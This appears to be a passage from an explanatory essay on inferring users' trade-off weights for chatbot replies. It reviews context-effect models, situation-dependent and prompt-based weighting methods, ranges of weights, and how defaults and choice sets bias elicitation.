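| Data | Standard logit model | RUMnet, a context-free neural network | DeepHalo |
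|---|---|---|---|
| London travel, 81,086 observations | 42.1% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Expedia hotels, 275,609 transactions | 7.2% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

DeepHalo did best on both, but RUMnet achieved most of the improvement on the London data without any context effects. On a smaller dataset of shopping trips in San Francisco, DeepHalo fitted the choices almost as well when limited to the effects of single options and pairs, so larger groups added very little for those trips.

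Better predictions don't prove that any individual's trade-offs shifted. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate DeepHalo with invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up each get half the market when they are the only two on sale. When Pepsi is added, Coke's share falls to 1% and 7-Up's stays at 50%. DeepHalo represents this as Pepsi lowering the utility of Coke relative to 7-Up. But the same shares could result if every shopper had a fixed ranking, with half of them preferring either cola to 7-Up and nearly all of that half preferring Pepsi to Coke.

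To separate shifting preferences from differences in taste, a system needs many choices by the same person from different choice sets. A chatbot user may make only a few dozen choices, far fewer than the Expedia data contain.

Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so if a decoy makes people more likely to choose its target over a competitor, no amount of choice data can show whether the target became more attractive or the competitor less so. Offering only two options doesn't solve this, because each may affect how attractive the other is. DeepHalo can predict what a user will choose from a particular set, but it can't identify a context-free value for each reply.

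### Weights that depend on the situation

Users want some of these shifts. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should keep its distance from a hot stove but can pass freely over a cold one. The person's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more for safety when the stove is hot.

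A system could represent changing trade-offs with calibrated features, which take a raw measurement, such as distance from the stove, and adjust it for the situation, such as the stove's temperature. The weights on the calibrated features stay fixed.

The same idea could work for a chatbot. Suppose a user gives warmth a weight of 0.7 and brevity a weight of 0.3, and chooses between a long reply that scores 8 for warmth and 3 for brevity and a short one that scores 4 for warmth and 9 for brevity. In a condolence letter, the long reply's four extra points of warmth are worth 2.8 and the short reply's six extra points of brevity are worth 1.8, so the user wants the long reply. In a weather report, a point of warmth might count for only a quarter as much. The extra warmth is then worth 0.7, less than the 1.8 for brevity, so the user wants the short reply.

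If choices between weather reports were the only data, a weight of 0.37 on warmth would fit them equally well. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore ask separate questions about each feature. They show a person two situations and ask, for example, in which one the robot better respects the need to keep away from the stove. The person can also answer that there is no difference.

In simulations, their method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with up to ten times fewer questions about overall preferences. Its advantage was smaller when all three features depended on the situation. The simulated users also had preferences of exactly the form the method assumes.

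Twelve people then taught the system how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the raw ones, even after 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off after about 50. Six people had broadly the same preference about the sharp utensil, while the other six described five different variations, so a single rule would have suited only about half the group.

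The study didn't test whether the answers would change with a new default. The method also requires features that people can understand and judge separately, and distance from a stove is easier to judge this way than the warmth of a reply.

### Weights chosen by the prompt

The Preference Orchestrator, by Liu and colleagues, learns to propose weights for each prompt from existing data in which people preferred one reply to another. It scores the preferred reply on every objective and converts the scores into weights, giving more weight to objectives with higher scores. If a preferred reply scores 2 for honesty and 1 for helpfulness, and the setting that controls how strongly the weights favor higher scores is 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

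But a high score is weak evidence that an objective mattered, because the calculation ignores the rejected reply and so can't measure what people gave up. The rejected reply might have scored 3 for honesty, in which case people preferred the other one despite its lower honesty.

The method still improved the replies. A model trained with prompt-based weights won 47.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the replies, compared with 41.4% for a model trained with equal weights. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the figures were 63.5% and 44.2%. Varying the weights by prompt thus seems useful, even though two people who enter the same prompt get the same weights, which therefore don't represent either person's own trade-offs.

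Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that prompt-based weights are better. They assume that each prompt has a correct weight vector, and argue that fixed weights therefore leave a lasting error, while the error of learned weights shrinks with more data. As printed, though, the theorem gives only a lower bound for each error, so the error of learned weights could stay large even as its lower bound falls to zero.

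MATO, a method by Luo and colleagues, also changes the weights while the model is writing. It multiplies each of the user's starting weights by e^(−R/τ), where R is an estimate of how well the text so far serves that weight's objective, then rescales the results to sum to one. A higher τ keeps the weights closer to the user's.

Suppose a user enters equal weights, and the text so far has an R of 2 for warmth and 1 for brevity. With a τ of 1, the weights become 0.27 for warmth and 0.73 for brevity. With a τ of 10, they stay close to equal, at 0.48 and 0.52. In a test with a small model, removing this adjustment lowered the average score across the user's objectives from 2.99 to 2.88 out of 5.

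The adjustment favours balanced replies, even when a linear weighted sum with the user's weights would favour a lopsided one. This could help a user with curved preferences, who dislikes a very low score on anything. The adjustment doesn't correct for loss aversion or decoys, because the system takes the starting weights as given. Luo and colleagues say that inferring preferences is outside the scope of their work.

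### Who decides which contexts count?

If weights can depend on the situation, someone has to decide which of its features may change them. A network that takes the current default as an input could learn to treat a user as wanting more warmth whenever the default is warm. It would predict the user's choices well by reproducing the effect of the default.

Designers partly decide which differences between situations matter when they choose what information the network receives. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues leave more of this decision to users, who can say that a difference doesn't matter. With the Preference Orchestrator, the decision depends on the pooled judgments of whoever labelled the training data.

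The user seems the best judge, in most cases, of which changes in preference a system should follow. Most people would presumably approve of a system that writes warmer condolence letters than weather reports, and disapprove of one whose writing depends on the order in which it once showed them two replies. It is less obvious what the system should learn when someone chooses warmer replies late at night, since they may want more comfort then, or may just be too tired to compare the options carefully.

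If a user seems to choose warmer replies at night, a system could show them the same two replies at different times of day, without mentioning the pattern, and then show them any differences in their choices. This would be better than asking, "You choose warmer replies at night. Should I keep writing them that way?" People in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they hadn't made, so a simple yes would be weak evidence.

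Defaults are the hardest case. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, a starting point can count as part of the outcome if the loss is real, so a user could reasonably want the system to respect what they are used to.

### Keeping a range of weights

A system can work with many sets of weights instead of settling on one. In *preference programming*, which Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) review, an analyst keeps every set of weights compatible with what the person has said so far. If one option scores higher than another under all of these sets, the analyst can recommend it. If not, the analyst can ask another question or apply a rule for deciding under uncertainty.

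Suppose the baseline questions have narrowed a user's weight on warmth to between 0.4 and 0.6, and a short reply scores higher than a long one at every weight below 0.6. The system can then write the short reply without asking. For other pairs of replies, which one scores higher depends on where the weight falls within that range.

| Replies (warmth, brevity) | Totals at a weight of 0.4 | Totals at a weight of 0.6 | Reasonable action |
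|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) and (4, 9) | 5.0 and 7.0 | 6.0 and 6.0 | Write the second |
| (6, 5) and (5, 6) | 5.4 and 5.6 | 5.6 and 5.4 | Write either |
| (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 4.2 and 5.8 | 5.8 and 4.2 | Ask |

In the second row, a wrong guess loses the user at most 0.2 points, which probably isn't enough to justify asking a question, but in the third row it could lose them 1.6 points.

A more detailed version gives each possible weight a probability. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this for a system that merges several specialised models. In a story-writing test, the distribution for a persona called Literary put more weight on imagery and elegant prose, while the one for Librarian put more on coherence and avoiding purple prose. In some tests, the system produced better results for personas whose weights were less uncertain. But it used only the average weights to build each persona's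 model, so the uncertainty didn't affect what the model wrote.

A distribution can also be narrow and still wrong, for example if all of a user's choices come from one warm default. The designer has to distinguish uncertainty due to few answers from variation between contexts. One way to do this is to estimate the weights separately for each default and keep a range that covers all the estimates. For a user with equal weights and a λ of 2, this can give the same range as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, from 1/3 to 2/3, and more answers won't shrink it.

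The main drawback of a wide range is that it leaves many choices undecided. A system that asks about each one becomes tiresome, and the answers to close choices are the most likely to depend on how it asks.

Keeping a range of possible weights for one user is different from training a model on many weights. The method by Lee and colleagues concentrates training on the weight vectors that the model currently handles worst, so a vector may come up often even if no user would ever choose it. The resulting distribution of weights therefore contains no information about what any user wants.

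The two approaches can be combined. Lee and colleagues' model performed well across a wide range of weights, so a system could use such a model to write one reply for each end of a user's range. If the replies are nearly the same, the system doesn't need to ask which one the user prefers.

### Judging finished replies

Users could also choose between such replies without seeing a weight. They know more about a reply they have read than about a setting of 70% warmth, and decoys seem to have less influence when people can experience the options. If users can change their minds later, they can learn from experience. Liu and Trueblood's workers changed their preferences once they had to do the jobs they chose.

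But someone still has to decide which replies to show, and this choice set again affects which one the user picks. Suppose a chatbot writes three replies with weights on warmth of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A user who likes to compromise will pick the one at 0.5. If the chatbot had used 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the same user might have picked the one at 0.7. Showing two replies at a time removes the middle option but not background contrast.

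The starting point matters too, because a user who adjusts a warm reply step by step may stop too soon. Lahtinen and colleagues cite a 1990 recommendation to use different starting points in such interactive searches. A chatbot could run the search once from a warm reply and once from a brief one. The result is more trustworthy if the user settles on the same reply both times. Otherwise, the system has found a range of replies instead of a single preferred one.

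Later revisions have a similar weakness. A user who keeps a setting for months may be satisfied with it or may just be used to it. To find out which, a company could ask volunteers to try each style for a month, half starting with the warm style and half with the brief one, and then let them choose. If the order makes no difference, their choices probably reflect something stable. If most people keep whichever style they had last, giving them more chances to revise won't produce a single set of weights.
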